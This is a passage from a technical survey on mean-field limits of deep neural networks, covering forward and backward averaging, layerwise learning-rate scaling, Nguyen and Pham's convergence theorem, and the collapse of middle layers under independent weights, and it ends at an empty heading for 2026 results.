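The quantity that matters most is the rule's conditional mean,

$$f_j(w)=\int w_2\,\nu_j(dw_2\,|\,w),$$

the average weight that neuron $j$ gives to a first-layer neuron with weight vector $w$. In the example, $f_j(w)$ is 2 if the first entry of $w$ is positive and 0.5 otherwise.

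### The forward pass

Let $\rho_1$ be the distribution of weight vectors in the first layer. Self-averaging turns the input of second-layer neuron $j$ into an integral over all first-layer neurons:

$$h_{2,j}=\frac1{n_1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}w_{2,ji}\,\sigma(\langle w_{1,i},x\rangle)\;\approx\;\int f_j(w)\,\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle)\,\rho_1(dw)=:H_2(f_j;x).$$

Only the mean $f_j$ affects the limit. Each weight is $w_{2,ji}=f_j(w_{1,i})+\xi_{ji}$, where the deviations $\xi_{ji}$ are independent with mean zero given the first layer, so their total contribution to the average is of order $1/\sqrt{n_1}$. In the earlier ReLU example, the activations have mean 0.399 and mean square $\tfrac12$. If the weights have mean 1 and variance 1, the deviations add noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{0.5/n_1}$, which is 0.007 at a width of 10,000. A rule that always returns 1 and a rule that returns 0 or 2 with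 equal probability therefore give the same limit, 0.399.

The output is an average over second-layer neurons, each with its own function $f_j$ and output weight $\beta_j$. Let $\rho_2$ be the distribution of the pairs $(f,\beta)$. A second application of self-averaging gives

$$\hat y_n(x)=\frac1{n_2}\sum_{j=1}^{n_2}\beta_j\,\sigma(h_{2,j})\;\approx\;\int\beta\,\sigma\big(H_2(f;x)\big)\,\rho_2(df,d\beta)=:\hat y(x).$$

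The two distributions $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the complete state of the limiting network.

### Why a shared first layer does no harm

The second application of self-averaging looks doubtful, because the terms $\beta_j\sigma(h_{2,j})$ all depend on the same first-layer neurons. If the first layer happens to contain slightly too many strongly active neurons, every second-layer input is too large at once.

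In the ReLU example we can calculate the size of this effect. Two second-layer inputs have covariance $0.341/n_1$, where 0.341 is the variance of a first-layer activation, and each has variance $0.841/n_1$. Their correlation is therefore 0.41 at every width. But the covariance, which decides whether an average converges, falls as $1/n_1$. If the output weights also have mean 1 and variance 1, the output has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of approximately

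$$\frac{0.341}{n_1}+\frac{0.159}{n_2}.$$

With 1,000 neurons in each layer, the standard deviation is 0.022. With 100 neurons in the first layer and a million in the second, it is 0.058, because widening the second layer does not remove the error that all its neurons share through the first layer. Averaging still works because this shared error is small.

Nguyen proves this for networks of any fixed number of layers whose weights are fresh random draws. We draw the first-layer weight vectors from $\rho_1$ and the pairs $(f_j,\beta_j)$ from $\rho_2$, and set $w_{2,ji}=f_j(w_{1,i})$. We compare this network with a hybrid whose second-layer neurons receive the exact inputs $H_2(f_j;x)$.

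- The hybrid's output is an average of $n_2$ independent terms, so it differs from the limit by about $1/\sqrt{n_2}$.
- The real network differs from the hybrid only through the errors in the second-layer inputs. For a given $f_j$, the input $h_{2,j}$ is an average over $n_1$ independent first-layer neurons, so its error is about $1/\sqrt{n_1}$. The output changes by at most a constant times the average size of these errors, whether they cancel or all have the same sign.

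The second step never needs the second-layer neurons to be independent of one another. In a network with $L$ hidden layers, the same exchange works one layer at a time, and the errors add up:

$$\mathbb E\,\big|\hat y_n(x)-\hat y(x)\big|\;\le\;C\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_\ell}}.$$

The narrowest layer dominates the sum. The proof assumes that the weights are bounded and that the hidden activation functions are bounded and change at a limited rate, which excludes ReLU.

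By the same sampling argument as in the two-layer case, the lowest risk of a finite network approaches the lowest risk of the limit as all the widths grow. The rate, $1/\sqrt{n_\ell}$, is slower than the $K/n$ that Mei and colleagues proved for two-layer networks. Their proof used the fact that a sampled two-layer network is correct on average, so only its variance raises the squared loss. In a deeper network, the nonlinear function acts on inputs that already contain errors, which generally shifts the average output too.

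### The backward pass

The backward signal of a second-layer neuron is $b_{2,j}=\beta_j\,\sigma'(h_{2,j})$, a single product. In the limit it becomes $B_2(\beta_j,f_j;x)=\beta_j\,\sigma'(H_2(f_j;x))$. A first-layer neuron receives a sum of these signals, weighted by its outgoing connections, and this sum is the reason why Nguyen uses random rules. It runs over second-layer neurons $j$, while the first-layer neuron $i$ stays fixed. With respect to this sum, the weights $w_{2,1i},w_{2,2i},\dots$ are independent draws, one from each rule $\nu_j(\cdot\,|\,w_{1,i})$. That is exactly the form that the self-averaging postulate covers, with $w_{2,ji}$ as the random quantity $A_j$. The result is

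$$b_{1,i}=\sigma'(h_{1,i})\,\frac1{n_2}\sum_{j=1}^{n_2}w_{2,ji}\,b_{2,j}\;\approx\;\sigma'(\langle w_{1,i},x\rangle)\int f(w_{1,i})\,B_2(\beta,f;x)\,\rho_2(df,d\beta)=:B_1(w_{1,i};x).$$

Again only the conditional mean $f$ appears. The weight $w_{2,ji}$ and $b_{2,j}$ are not independent, because $w_{2,ji}$ also affects $h_{2,j}$ in the forward pass. This dependence vanishes as the first layer widens, because $w_{2,ji}$ is one of $n_1$ weights in the average, and changing it by 1 changes $h_{2,j}$ by only about $1/n_1$.

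In the same example, if the middle weights and output weights are independent with mean 1 and variance 1, and all second-layer ReLUs are active, each product $w_{2,ji}\beta_j$ has mean 1 and variance 3. An active first-layer neuron then receives a backward signal of $1\pm0.055$ at $n_2=1{,}000$, where 0.055 is the standard deviation. A hidden neuron's forward input thus becomes predictable when the layer before it is wide, and its backward signal becomes predictable when the layer after it is wide.

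### Why the middle weights need a larger learning rate

The chain rule gives three kinds of derivative:

$$\frac{\partial\hat y_n}{\partial\beta_j}=\frac{1}{n_2}\,\sigma(h_{2,j}),\qquad
\frac{\partial\hat y_n}{\partial w_{2,ji}}=\frac{1}{n_1n_2}\,b_{2,j}\,\sigma(h_{1,i}),\qquad
\frac{\partial\hat y_n}{\partial w_{1,ik}}=\frac{1}{n_1}\,b_{1,i}\,x_k.$$

A middle weight $w_{2,ji}$ affects the output along a single path, which passes through both averages and so picks up a factor of $1/(n_1n_2)$. A first-layer weight affects the output along $n_2$ paths, one through each second-layer neuron. Each of these paths has the same factor, and summing over them cancels the $n_2$, leaving $1/n_1$.

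The four-neuron network from the beginning confirms the middle formula. For the weight $w_{2,11}$, $b_{2,1}=2$ and $\sigma(h_{1,1})=3$, so the derivative should be $2\cdot3/4=1.5$. Raising the weight from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from 2.5 to 2.65, as predicted.

Nguyen chooses the learning rates so that the pre-activations, the output and their changes per step all stay of order one. The updates of $\beta$, $W_2$ and $W_1$ are therefore multiplied by $n_2$, $n_1n_2$ and $n_1$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the matrices of first-layer and middle weights. Every middle weight moves by about $\alpha$ per step, and so does every second-layer input, because it is an average over the moving weights. In a network with more layers, the factor for each weight matrix between hidden layers is its number of entries, and the factor for the output weights is the width of the last hidden layer.

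If we instead multiplied every learning rate by a common width $n$, as in the two-layer case, the middle weights would move by only $\alpha/n$ per step. Over a training time of 10 at width 1,000 they would change by about 0.01, and in the limit they would not learn at all. Hajjar, Chizat and Giraud describe the same separation in *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021). In their networks with a common width $m$, the gradients of the intermediate layers scale as $1/m^2$ and those of the input and output layers as $1/m$.

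### The limiting equations of training

Letting the learning rate go to zero and replacing every sum with its integral gives the motion of each kind of neuron. With $\mathcal L'$ for the derivative of the loss at the limiting output, a first-layer weight vector and an output weight obey

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L'\,B_1(w;x)\,x\big],\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=-\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L'\,\sigma(H_2(f;x))\big].$$

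A middle weight between a first-layer neuron at $w$ and a second-layer neuron $(f,\beta)$ changes at the rate

$$G=-\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L'\,B_2(\beta,f;x)\,\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle)\big].$$

This rate does not contain the weight itself, so all the weights that a rule could have generated for the same $w$ shift by the same amount, and the deviation $\xi_{ji}$ of each weight from its conditional mean keeps its initial value throughout training. The random part of the middle weights therefore does not affect the averages.

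What remains is an equation for $f$. A complication is that $f$ assigns a value to each position $w$, while the first-layer neurons move. When a neuron moves from $w$ to $w+dw$ in a time $dt$, its connecting weight has to change by $G\,dt$ along the way, which gives

$$\partial_tf(w)+\Big\langle\nabla f(w),\frac{dw}{dt}\Big\rangle=G.$$

Only positions where first-layer neurons actually sit affect either pass, so Nguyen can let the equation hold for all $w$ without changing any output.

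He predicts that the finite network follows this system if both start from the same $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, the widths go to infinity and the learning rate goes to zero. At any fixed training time $t$, the average over the data of any smooth bounded function of the label and the network's output should then converge in probability to its value for the limiting system. He expects the same for test data from a different distribution.

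Unlike the two-layer risk, the risk with the extra layer is generally not convex in the pair $(\rho_1,\rho_2)$. The output is still linear in $\rho_2$, but $\rho_1$ enters inside the nonlinear function $\sigma(H_2(f;x))$. The lack of convexity does not affect the averaging, but it removes the usual starting point for proving that training finds a global minimum.

### The connectivity rule

Whether a neuron receives an average depends on how densely it connects to the neighbouring layer. The three-layer network contains these sums:

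| Where | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer neuron $i$ | Sum over $d$ input coordinates: no averaging | Average over all $n_2$ second-layer neurons |
| Second-layer neuron $j$ | Average over all $n_1$ first-layer neurons | Only its own output weight $\beta_j$: no averaging |
| Output | Average over all $n_2$ second-layer neurons | Start of the backward pass |

Every first-layer neuron connects to every second-layer neuron, and averaging occurs between these layers in both the forward and backward passes. Each output weight $\beta_j$, however, belongs to only one second-layer neuron. Nguyen represents these weights as a third layer of neurons connected one-to-one to the second, and the output is a single average over that third layer. In the backward pass, a second-layer neuron therefore receives its own $\beta_j$ rather than an average, like the hidden neurons of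 a two-layer network.

In a network with $L$ hidden layers, the forward input averages at hidden layers 2 to $L$, the backward signal averages at hidden layers 1 to $L-1$, and the output is one more average. A five-layer network has four hidden layers, so averaging occurs in seven places, compared with one in a two-layer network.

A classifier for ten classes has ten outputs, so each neuron in the last hidden layer receives a backward sum of ten terms, one per output weight. The number of terms stays fixed as the network widens, so this sum does not average either and remains specific to the neuron.

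Nguyen expects the same averaging if $w\,\sigma(h)$ is replaced by any other function of one weight and one pre-activation, as long as the sum has one term per neuron and the factor $1/n$. He applies the same reasoning to convolutional networks, with channels in place of neurons.

### Experiments with fully connected networks

Nguyen describes his derivation as non-rigorous. The random rules are not observable, because a trained network contains only one draw for each pair of neurons, and many rules could have produced it. Nguyen acknowledges this in his 2020 thesis, *Mean field limit in neural network learning*, which presents both the heuristic approach and a rigorous one. The rigorous approach is the framework of Nguyen and Pham's *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks* (2020), which covers training as well as random draws. A month after Nguyen's paper,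 Justin Sirignano and Konstantinos Spiliopoulos also obtained a law of large numbers for multilayer networks. Their paper, *Mean Field Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), stresses that this result does not follow straightforwardly from the case of one hidden layer.

Nguyen had no proof, so he relied on experiments. He trained networks that differed only in width and checked whether their loss and error curves merged as the width grew. All hidden layers of a network had the same width $n$, the activation function was usually ReLU, and each training step used 100 examples.

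| Task | Layers | Widths |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian clouds with the same centre, 32 inputs | 5 | 50 to 800 |
| MNIST (images of handwritten digits) | 3, 4 and 5 | 100 to 1,600 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) | 3, 4 and 5 | 200 to 2,400 |

In every case, the curves were closer together at larger $n$ throughout training. This held even on CIFAR-10, where the networks overfitted, and also for networks with tanh in place of ReLU. If deviations fall as $1/\sqrt n$, those at width 1,600 should be a quarter of those at width 100, but Nguyen presents the agreement as plots and does not measure a rate. He also does not solve the limiting equations numerically, so the runs are more direct evidence that a width-independent limit exists than that his formula for it is correct. For two-layer networks, Mei and colleagues had compared simulations with the limiting equation itself.

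The curves would also match if the networks' outputs barely changed during training, but these networks did learn. The four-layer network of width 800 reached a test error of about 43% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 90%. Nguyen compares this with the error of more than 45% that other researchers had reported for a 200-layer fully connected network with carefully chosen zero-mean starting weights. That network was meant to show that extremely deep networks can be trained, so the comparison shows only that $1/n$ scaling does not severely impair learning. When the inputs were features from VGG16, a convolutional network already trained on a large image collection, a four-layer network of width 800 reached an error of about 14%.

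Nguyen drew the initial first-layer weights with mean 0 and variance $2/d$, set the biases to zero, and gave all later weights a mean of 1. If the later weights had mean zero, $f_j(w)$ would be 0 and the second-layer inputs would vanish as the width grows. In experiments by Hajjar and colleagues, networks with six hidden layers of width 1,024, $1/n$ scaling and zero-mean initial weights stayed at 9.8% accuracy on MNIST, which is chance level.

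With a mean of 1, every pre-activation after the first layer starts near the same positive number, the average first-layer activation. All ReLUs after the first layer are therefore active at the start and pass their input on unchanged. Nguyen infers that these layers become nonlinear during training, since the network reaches near-zero error on the Gaussian clouds, which no linear classifier can separate. That inference is weak because the first-layer ReLUs already make the network nonlinear. He has better evidence from MNIST and CIFAR-10, where a significant fraction of the pre-activations in each layer were non-positive by the end of training.

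### Same starting output, different training

Nguyen compared pairs of networks that differed only in the standard deviation $\tau_2$ of the weights after the first layer. He used 0.1 and 3 for the Gaussian clouds, and 0.1 and 2 for four-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In a wide network, the deviations of these weights from their mean average out, so the two networks of each pair start out computing the same function, up to finite-width errors. But their training curves clearly differed, and for each value of $\tau_2$ the curves of different widths again approached one another.

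Nguyen explains that each $\tau_2$ corresponds to a different starting state of the limiting system. Under the connectivity rule, only the conditional mean of the weights matters in the middle layers, and it is 1 for both networks. The starting states differ in the output weights, which also have standard deviation $\tau_2$ and act individually on the last hidden neurons. Practically all output weights are positive when $\tau_2=0.1$, but about 31% are negative when $\tau_2=2$, and the corresponding neurons receive backward signals of the opposite sign.

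The starting output depends only on the average of the output weights, but their spread affects the speed of learning from the first step. The update of a weight into last-layer neuron $j$ is proportional to $\beta_j$, and the effect of that update on the output is multiplied by $\beta_j$ again. Summed over neurons, these updates change the output in proportion to the average of $\beta_j^2$, which is $1+\tau_2^2$. This average is 1.01 for $\tau_2=0.1$, 5 for $\tau_2=2$ and 10 for $\tau_2=3$.

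All of these runs started from independent weights. This is a special case for networks with four or more layers, where Nguyen and Pham later proved that it makes the middle layers degenerate. The experiments therefore did not test the more varied rules $f_j$ that the formalism allows.

### Fluctuations that cross layers

In a deep network of finite width, deviations from the limit travel between layers in both directions. Pham and Nguyen (2021), in *Limiting fluctuation and trajectorial stability of multilayer neural networks*, describe these deviations to leading order for any fixed number of layers. They write a hidden neuron's input as the expected value of weight times activation for a random neuron in the previous layer, and its backward signal as the corresponding expected value for a random neuron in the next layer. In the limit, the random neuron is drawn from a fixed probability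 distribution instead of a list of $N$ neurons, where $N$ is the width of every hidden layer.

Their description separates two sources of deviation, both of order $1/\sqrt N$:

- **Sampling.** Keep the weights that the limiting system assigns to $N$ sampled neurons per layer, and compute both passes with averages over these neurons instead of integrals. The resulting errors, multiplied by $\sqrt N$, become Gaussian as $N$ grows.
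- **Response.** In a real network, these errors alter the gradients, so the weights drift away from the ones that the limiting system assigns. The drift in one layer then alters the signals that neighbouring layers receive. Pham and Nguyen capture this with a system of differential equations, which the Gaussian errors drive.

The split explains how correlations between second-layer inputs develop during training. At the start, these inputs share only the sampling error of the first layer. Later, the backward pass carries errors from the second layer to the first, and the next forward pass carries them back to the whole second layer.

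Despite this feedback, training can reduce the randomness of the output. Pham and Nguyen prove that the width times the variance of the output eventually goes to zero if the network starts at a global optimum or converges to one fast enough. The same happened in the two-layer toy case, where training removed the randomness of the starting values from the output. The theorem assumes bounded, smooth hidden nonlinear functions, equal widths and training on the exact gradient, so it excludes the noise from random training examples, which contributed a separate term in the two-layer case. If some layers were much wider than others, Pham and Nguyen expect that a subset of the layers would dominate the fluctuations, as the narrow first layer did in the ReLU example.

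## Deep networks started from independent weights: the proof of the limit and the collapse of the middle layers

Nguyen's derivation assumed, without proof, that neurons stay nearly independent during training. In 2019 and 2020, four groups proved versions of the limit without this assumption. The version by Nguyen and Pham covers the widest range of starting weights. Most networks start from i.i.d. weights, and Nguyen and Pham also showed that in a network with four or more layers and 1/n scaling, averaging then gives every neuron in a middle layer the same input, so they all compute the same function.

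In this section $L$ counts layers of weights, so the hidden layers are numbered 1 to $L-1$. The matrix $W_\ell$ contains the weights into hidden layer $\ell$, and $W_L$ contains the output weights $\beta_j$.

### A fixed population of neurons

Nguyen described a neuron by a random rule that generates its incoming weights. Nguyen and Pham instead choose, for each hidden layer, a set of labels, one for each possible neuron, and a probability distribution over the set. The weight between a neuron labelled $c$ and a neuron labelled $c'$ in the next layer is a function $w_\ell(t,c,c')$ of the two labels and the training time $t$. Nguyen and Pham call the labels, their distributions and the starting functions together a neuronal embedding. To build a network of any width, we draw a label for each neuron from its layer's distribution and compute the starting weights from the starting functions.

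For example, let the labels be uniform between 0 and 1, and let $w_2(0,c,c')$ be 2 if $c<c'$ and 0 otherwise. If all first-layer activations are 1, a second-layer neuron labelled 0.5 receives an input of 1 in the limit, and one labelled 0.25 receives 0.5. A network with ten neurons per layer and a network with ten million both sample their neurons from the same population.

The limiting equations replace sums over neurons with averages over labels:

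$$H_\ell(t,x,c')=\mathbb E_{C}\big[w_\ell(t,C,c')\,\sigma(H_{\ell-1}(t,x,C))\big],$$

$$B_{\ell-1}(t,x,c)=\sigma'(H_{\ell-1}(t,x,c))\;\mathbb E_{C'}\big[w_\ell(t,c,C')\,B_\ell(t,x,C')\big],$$

$$\partial_t w_\ell(t,c,c')=-\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L'\,B_\ell(t,x,c')\,\sigma(H_{\ell-1}(t,x,c))\big].$$

Here $C$ and $C'$ are random labels from layers $\ell-1$ and $\ell$, and the last average runs over the data. Nguyen's equation for the middle weights needed an extra term because it attached weights to the moving positions of first-layer neurons. This term disappears here because labels do not move.

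Independent starting weights fit the scheme less easily, because every pair of neurons in adjacent layers needs its own random weight. Nguyen and Pham start with $M$ possible neurons in each layer, attach an independent weight to every such pair, and draw $n$ neurons per layer without repeats. Excluding repeats makes the draws slightly dependent, but the effect is at most of order $n/M$. One population therefore works for all networks much narrower than $M$, and they then let $M$ go to infinity.

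### The coupling argument and the main theorem

The proof extends the twin argument of Mei and colleagues from neurons to weights. The twin of a weight is the value that the limiting equations assign to the same pair of labels. Nguyen and Pham compare the real network and the twins with an intermediate network, which has the same finite widths and starting weights as the real one but trains on the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. The intermediate network differs from the twins only because it averages over sampled neurons, and from the real network only because real training takes finite steps on random examples.

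Sampling errors arise at every hidden layer and propagate through the forward and backward passes, so they affect the gradients of all weights. As in the two-layer case, Grönwall's inequality bounds how fast the resulting gap between the weights and their twins can grow.

Let $D_T$ be the root-mean-square distance between weights and their twins, with each weight taken at its worst moment up to time $T$ and the worst weight matrix counted. Let $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest widths and $\alpha$ the learning rate. The theorem bounds the distance by

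$$D_T\le K\big(n_{\min}^{-c_1}+\alpha^{c_1}\big)\sqrt{\log\!\big(n_{\max}^2/\delta+e\big)}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta-KL\,n_{\max}\exp(-K n_{\min}^{c_2})$. The constants satisfy $0<c_1<\tfrac12$ and $0<c_2<\tfrac1{52}$. The bound holds once $n_{\min}$ is large enough and $\alpha$ small enough for the given $T$ and $L$.

The narrowest hidden layer determines the accuracy, while the widest appears only in a logarithm and in the failure probability. The layers may therefore grow at the same or different rates, as long as none is exponentially wider than the narrowest. The theorem is far from practical widths because the failure probability depends on $n^{c_2}$. Even at the upper limit $c_2=\tfrac1{52}$, $n^{c_2}$ is only 1.19 at a width of 10,000, and it reaches 10 at a width of $10^{52}$.

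The dependence on time and depth is also severe. For starting weights of size at most $B$, Nguyen and Pham bound the part of $D_T$ that comes from sampling by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\min}}\log\!\Big(\frac{2TL}{\delta}n_{\max}^2+e\Big)}\;\exp\!\big(K^{\kappa}(1+T^{\kappa})(1+B)\big),\qquad \kappa\le K^{L}.$$

The exponent was proportional to $T$ in the two-layer bound, but here it is a power of $T$, and that power may grow exponentially with depth. If $K$ were 2 and $\kappa$ took its largest value, the exponent for a three-layer network trained to $T=2$ would be at least $2^8(1+2^8)=65{,}792$. The theorem proves that the limit exists and that width controls the error, but Nguyen's experiments are a better guide to how wide a network has to be.

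The proof requires bounded, smooth hidden activation functions such as tanh, which excludes ReLU. The loss must have a bounded derivative, the distribution of the starting weights must have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and each training step must use a fresh example.

The theorem does not give the value of $c_1$. For equal widths and training on the exact gradient, Pham and Nguyen described fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt N$, which correspond to an exponent of $\tfrac12$. For two-layer networks, the fluctuation theorems describe the deviation from the limit as a signed distribution over weights, positive where the finite network has too many neurons and negative where it has too few. A deep network has no single distribution of this kind, because its weights belong to pairs of neurons. Pham and Nguyen therefore follow the deviation of the weights at each pair of labels.

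### Three other routes to the limit

Araújo, Oliveira and Yukimura (2019), in *A mean-field limit for certain deep neural networks*, study networks with at least three hidden layers and independent starting weights. Their basic unit is a path of weights that leads from the input through one neuron per layer to the output. The gradient of a weight depends on averages over the paths that connect it to the input and to the output. A weight deep inside the network has many paths on both sides, so these averages become deterministic and the weight decouples from all others. A weight in $W_2$ has only one path back to the input, through the first-layer weights of its sending neuron, and it stays dependent on those. Likewise, a weight in $W_{L-1}$ stays dependent on the one output weight that follows it. The distribution over paths therefore factorizes into

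$$\mu=\mu_{1,2}\times\mu_3\times\dots\times\mu_{L-2}\times\mu_{L-1,L}.$$

Araújo and colleagues kept the first and last layers at their random starting values because they lacked a technique for layers whose gradients scale differently with width. They expect layerwise learning rates like Nguyen's would remove the restriction.

In *Mean Field Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos train all layers but send the widths to infinity one hidden layer at a time. This avoids the errors that finite layers pass to one another, but it leaves open what happens when all layers have comparable widths, and they give no rate of convergence.

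In *Modeling from Features*, Fang, Lee and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron by its values on the training examples. With 1,000 examples, a neuron is a list of 1,000 numbers, however many incoming weights it has. Nguyen and Pham point out that this is one possible choice of labels in their framework. This description becomes awkward if there are infinitely many examples, because the list then becomes a function.

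### How the middle layers collapse

We can derive the collapse by following the averages through the network. Let the entries of each matrix $W_\ell$ be independent with mean $m_\ell$, and leave out the biases. First-layer neurons have different weight vectors, so their activations differ. A second-layer neuron averages over all of them:

$$h_{2,j}=\frac1{n_1}\sum_i w_{2,ji}\,\sigma(h_{1,i})\;\to\; m_2\,\mathbb E_w\big[\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle)\big]=:H_2(x).$$

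The index $j$ has disappeared because every second-layer neuron has its own weights sampled from the same distribution, and these produce the same average. A third-layer neuron then averages over identical neurons and receives $m_3\,\sigma(H_2(x))$, and the same happens in each later hidden layer.

We can check this in a finite network with the earlier ReLU example, where weights after the first layer have mean 1 and variance 1. At width 1,000, the inputs to the second-layer neurons are near 0.399 and differ from one another by about 0.022. The inputs to the third-layer neurons differ by about 0.013.

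The backward pass mirrors this. A neuron in the last hidden layer receives only its own output weight, so its signal $b_{L-1,j}=\beta_j\,\sigma'(H_{L-1}(x))$ is individual. One layer further back, each neuron averages over these signals:

$$b_{L-2,i}\;\to\;\sigma'(H_{L-2}(x))\;m_{L-1}\,m_L\,\sigma'(H_{L-1}(x)).$$

This is the same for all neurons $i$, and the neurons in each layer still share a common signal down to the second hidden layer. In the first hidden layer, the factor $\sigma'(h_{1,i})$ makes the signals differ between neurons again.

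A weight changes at the rate $-\mathbb E[\mathcal L'\,b_{\ell,j}\,\sigma(h_{\ell-1,i})]$, the product of its receiver's backward signal and its sender's activation, averaged over the data. This gives three cases when $L\ge5$:

| Weight matrix | Activation of the sending neuron | Backward signal of the receiving neuron | The weight's shift depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_2$ | individual | common | the sender's first-layer weights |
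| $W_3$ to $W_{L-2}$ | common | common | neither neuron |
| $W_{L-1}$ | common | individual | the receiver's output weight |

These dependences persist during training. In $W_2$, the shift of a weight depends only on its sender, so averaging over all senders still gives every second-layer neuron the same input. In $W_3$ to $W_{L-2}$, all weights shift by one common amount $s_\ell(t)$, and the layer computes

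$$H_\ell(t,x)=\big(m_\ell+s_\ell(t)\big)\,\sigma\big(H_{\ell-1}(t,x)\big).$$

A matrix of a million weights acts as a single adjustable number. The individual weights keep their starting differences, which cancel in every average.

### Which layers collapse at which depth

Nguyen and Pham prove both effects, and their layer counts agree with the hand calculation. All neurons of a layer compute the same function in hidden layers 2 to $L-2$, so this effect needs at least four layers of weights. All weights of a matrix shift by the same amount in $W_3$ to $W_{L-2}$, which needs at least five.

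| Layers of weights $L$ | Hidden layers whose neurons all compute one function | Matrices with one common shift |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | none |
| 4 | 2 | none |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | $W_3$ |
| 6 | 2 to 4 | $W_3$ and $W_4$ |
| 10 | 2 to 8 | $W_3$ to $W_8$ |

Three-layer networks avoid this collapse because their only middle weight matrix lies between the first-layer weights and the output weights. Each weight in this matrix shifts by an amount that depends on the first-layer weights of the neuron it comes from and the output weight of the neuron it feeds into. Second-layer neurons start out identical but become different as soon as training begins.

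Both results assume that all biases in a layer start at the same value. If they start at random values, middle neurons differ only through their starting bias, so two neurons with the same starting bias compute the same function throughout training. The common shift also requires training without a penalty on large weights. With a penalty that shrinks each weight at a rate $\lambda$, a middle weight instead follows $w(t)=e^{-\lambda t}w(0)+\text{a common term}$, and the neurons of the layer still coincide.

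Below the last hidden layer, the collapsed network passes on a single number per input. This number, $H_2(x)$, is exactly the output of an infinitely wide two-layer network, and everything after it is a function of that number. For a task with one output this need not be a severe restriction, since two-layer networks can approximate a wide range of functions. But the same calculation implies that, in the infinite-width limit of four-layer classifiers like the ones Nguyen trained on CIFAR-10, all ten outputs depend on an image only through this number.

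At a finite width, the neurons of a middle layer differ by amounts that shrink as the width grows. The theorem covers a fixed training time, and its bound on these differences grows very quickly with that time. Training a network of ordinary width for a long time could therefore make its middle neurons differ substantially, and the theorem does not determine when this would happen.

### Why zero-mean weights can stop training

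Weights are usually drawn with mean zero, so $m_2=0$. Under $1/n$ scaling, the limit $H_2(x)$ is then zero, which is worse than a collapse, and only fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt n$ reach the second hidden layer. If $\sigma(0)=0$, as for tanh or ReLU, each further layer averages over zero-mean weights again and adds another factor of $1/\sqrt n$, so the activations in hidden layer $\ell$ are of order $n^{-(\ell-1)/2}$. The backward signals shrink in the same way, starting from the output, and are of order $n^{-(L-1-\ell)/2}$.

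The rate of change of a middle weight is the product of the two:

$$b_{\ell,j}\,\sigma(h_{\ell-1,i})\;\sim\;n^{-(L-1-\ell)/2}\cdot n^{-(\ell-2)/2}=n^{-(L-3)/2}.$$

The layer index cancels, so all middle matrices are equally slow. The first-layer and output weights are slower still, at $n^{-(L-2)/2}$. In a three-layer network, the middle weights move at a speed of order one and get the other layers training. With four layers, all speeds vanish as the width grows. This explains why the network with six hidden layers of width 1,024 stayed at chance level on MNIST. It has $L=7$, so its middle weights initially move about a million times too slowly ($1024^{-2}\approx10^{-6}$).

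Hajjar and colleagues prove that for networks with four or more layers, smooth activation functions with $\sigma(0)=0$ and Nguyen's learning rates, the output stays at zero after any fixed number of steps as the width goes to infinity. If $\sigma(0)\neq0$, as for the sigmoid function, the first step changes the output, but to the same value for every input.

Raising the learning rate does not fix this if the rate scales with width in the same way at every step. The first step moves the middle weights only if the learning rate has an extra factor of $n^{(L-3)/2}$. After that step the signals are of order one, and a second step with the same factor would make them explode. Hajjar and colleagues prove this for activation functions that behave like a power of ReLU, with exponent 2 or higher, and confirm it numerically for ReLU itself.

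### Ways out

Hajjar and colleagues use the enlarged learning rates for only the first step, then return to Nguyen's. The first step amplifies the fluctuations, which differ from neuron to neuron, into weight changes of order one. The infinitely wide network therefore learns, and its neurons differ from one another. Its training matches that of a network whose middle weights start at the larger $1/\sqrt n$ scale, if the initial values of those weights are removed after the first step. The proof again assumes that the activation is a power of ReLU with exponent 2 or higher and that there are no biases after the first layer.

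The same paper tests two simpler remedies that work less well. Initial weights with a nonzero mean allow training at ordinary rates but lead to the common shift. Training also starts if the biases are not scaled by the factor $1/n$, but the updates then depend only weakly on the input data. In the experiments, both effects harmed learning.

**Correlated starting weights.** The collapse comes from the independence of the weights, so Nguyen and Pham propose starting weights that satisfy a condition they call bidirectional diversity. For a random neuron in a middle layer, the incoming weights form a function over the labels of the previous layer, and the outgoing weights form a function over the labels of the next. The condition requires this pair of functions to have a positive chance of lying close to any given pair of square-integrable functions. Independent weights don't satisfy it in networks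 with three or more layers, because their average over any sizeable group of neurons in the previous layer is always the same mean.

To see what diversity achieves, suppose that training has settled. The output weight of a neuron labelled $c$ no longer changes, so

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L'\,\sigma(H_{L-1}(x,c))\big]=0\quad\text{for almost every }c.$$

The error signal $\mathcal L'$ is then uncorrelated with the activation of every neuron in the last hidden layer. If these activations can approximate any function of the input, the average error signal must be zero at every input, which for a convex loss means the loss is as low as possible. In a collapsed network, the activations are all functions of the same number $H_2(x)$. If two equally likely inputs have the same value of $H_2$ and errors of $+1$ and $-1$, their contributions to every correlation cancel, so the output weights don't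 change to correct either error.

Nguyen and Pham prove that training preserves bidirectional diversity for any finite time, so only the starting weights need to have it. Their theorem shows that training reaches the lowest possible loss for any number of layers. It also covers non-convex losses, provided that the label is a function of the input and that the loss is zero wherever its derivative is. They prove similar results for two- and three-layer networks with i.i.d. weights. All of these theorems assume that the weights converge and that the speed of change in one layer goes to zero uniformly over neurons. That layer is the middle one in the three-layer theorem and the output layer in the others. The second assumption is demanding but hard to avoid, since they show that any network that reaches the lowest loss must satisfy it.

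A residual network has skip connections, which bypass layers. Fang and colleagues analyse a version in which these connections lead from the first hidden layer directly to the last. The diversity among first-layer neurons therefore reaches the last hidden layer without passing through the averages in between. Under suitable conditions, training reaches a global minimum if it converges. Nguyen and Pham note that the proof needs a convex loss, and that the diversity here comes from the architecture, whereas in their own theorem training preserves it.

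### Convergence results from 2026

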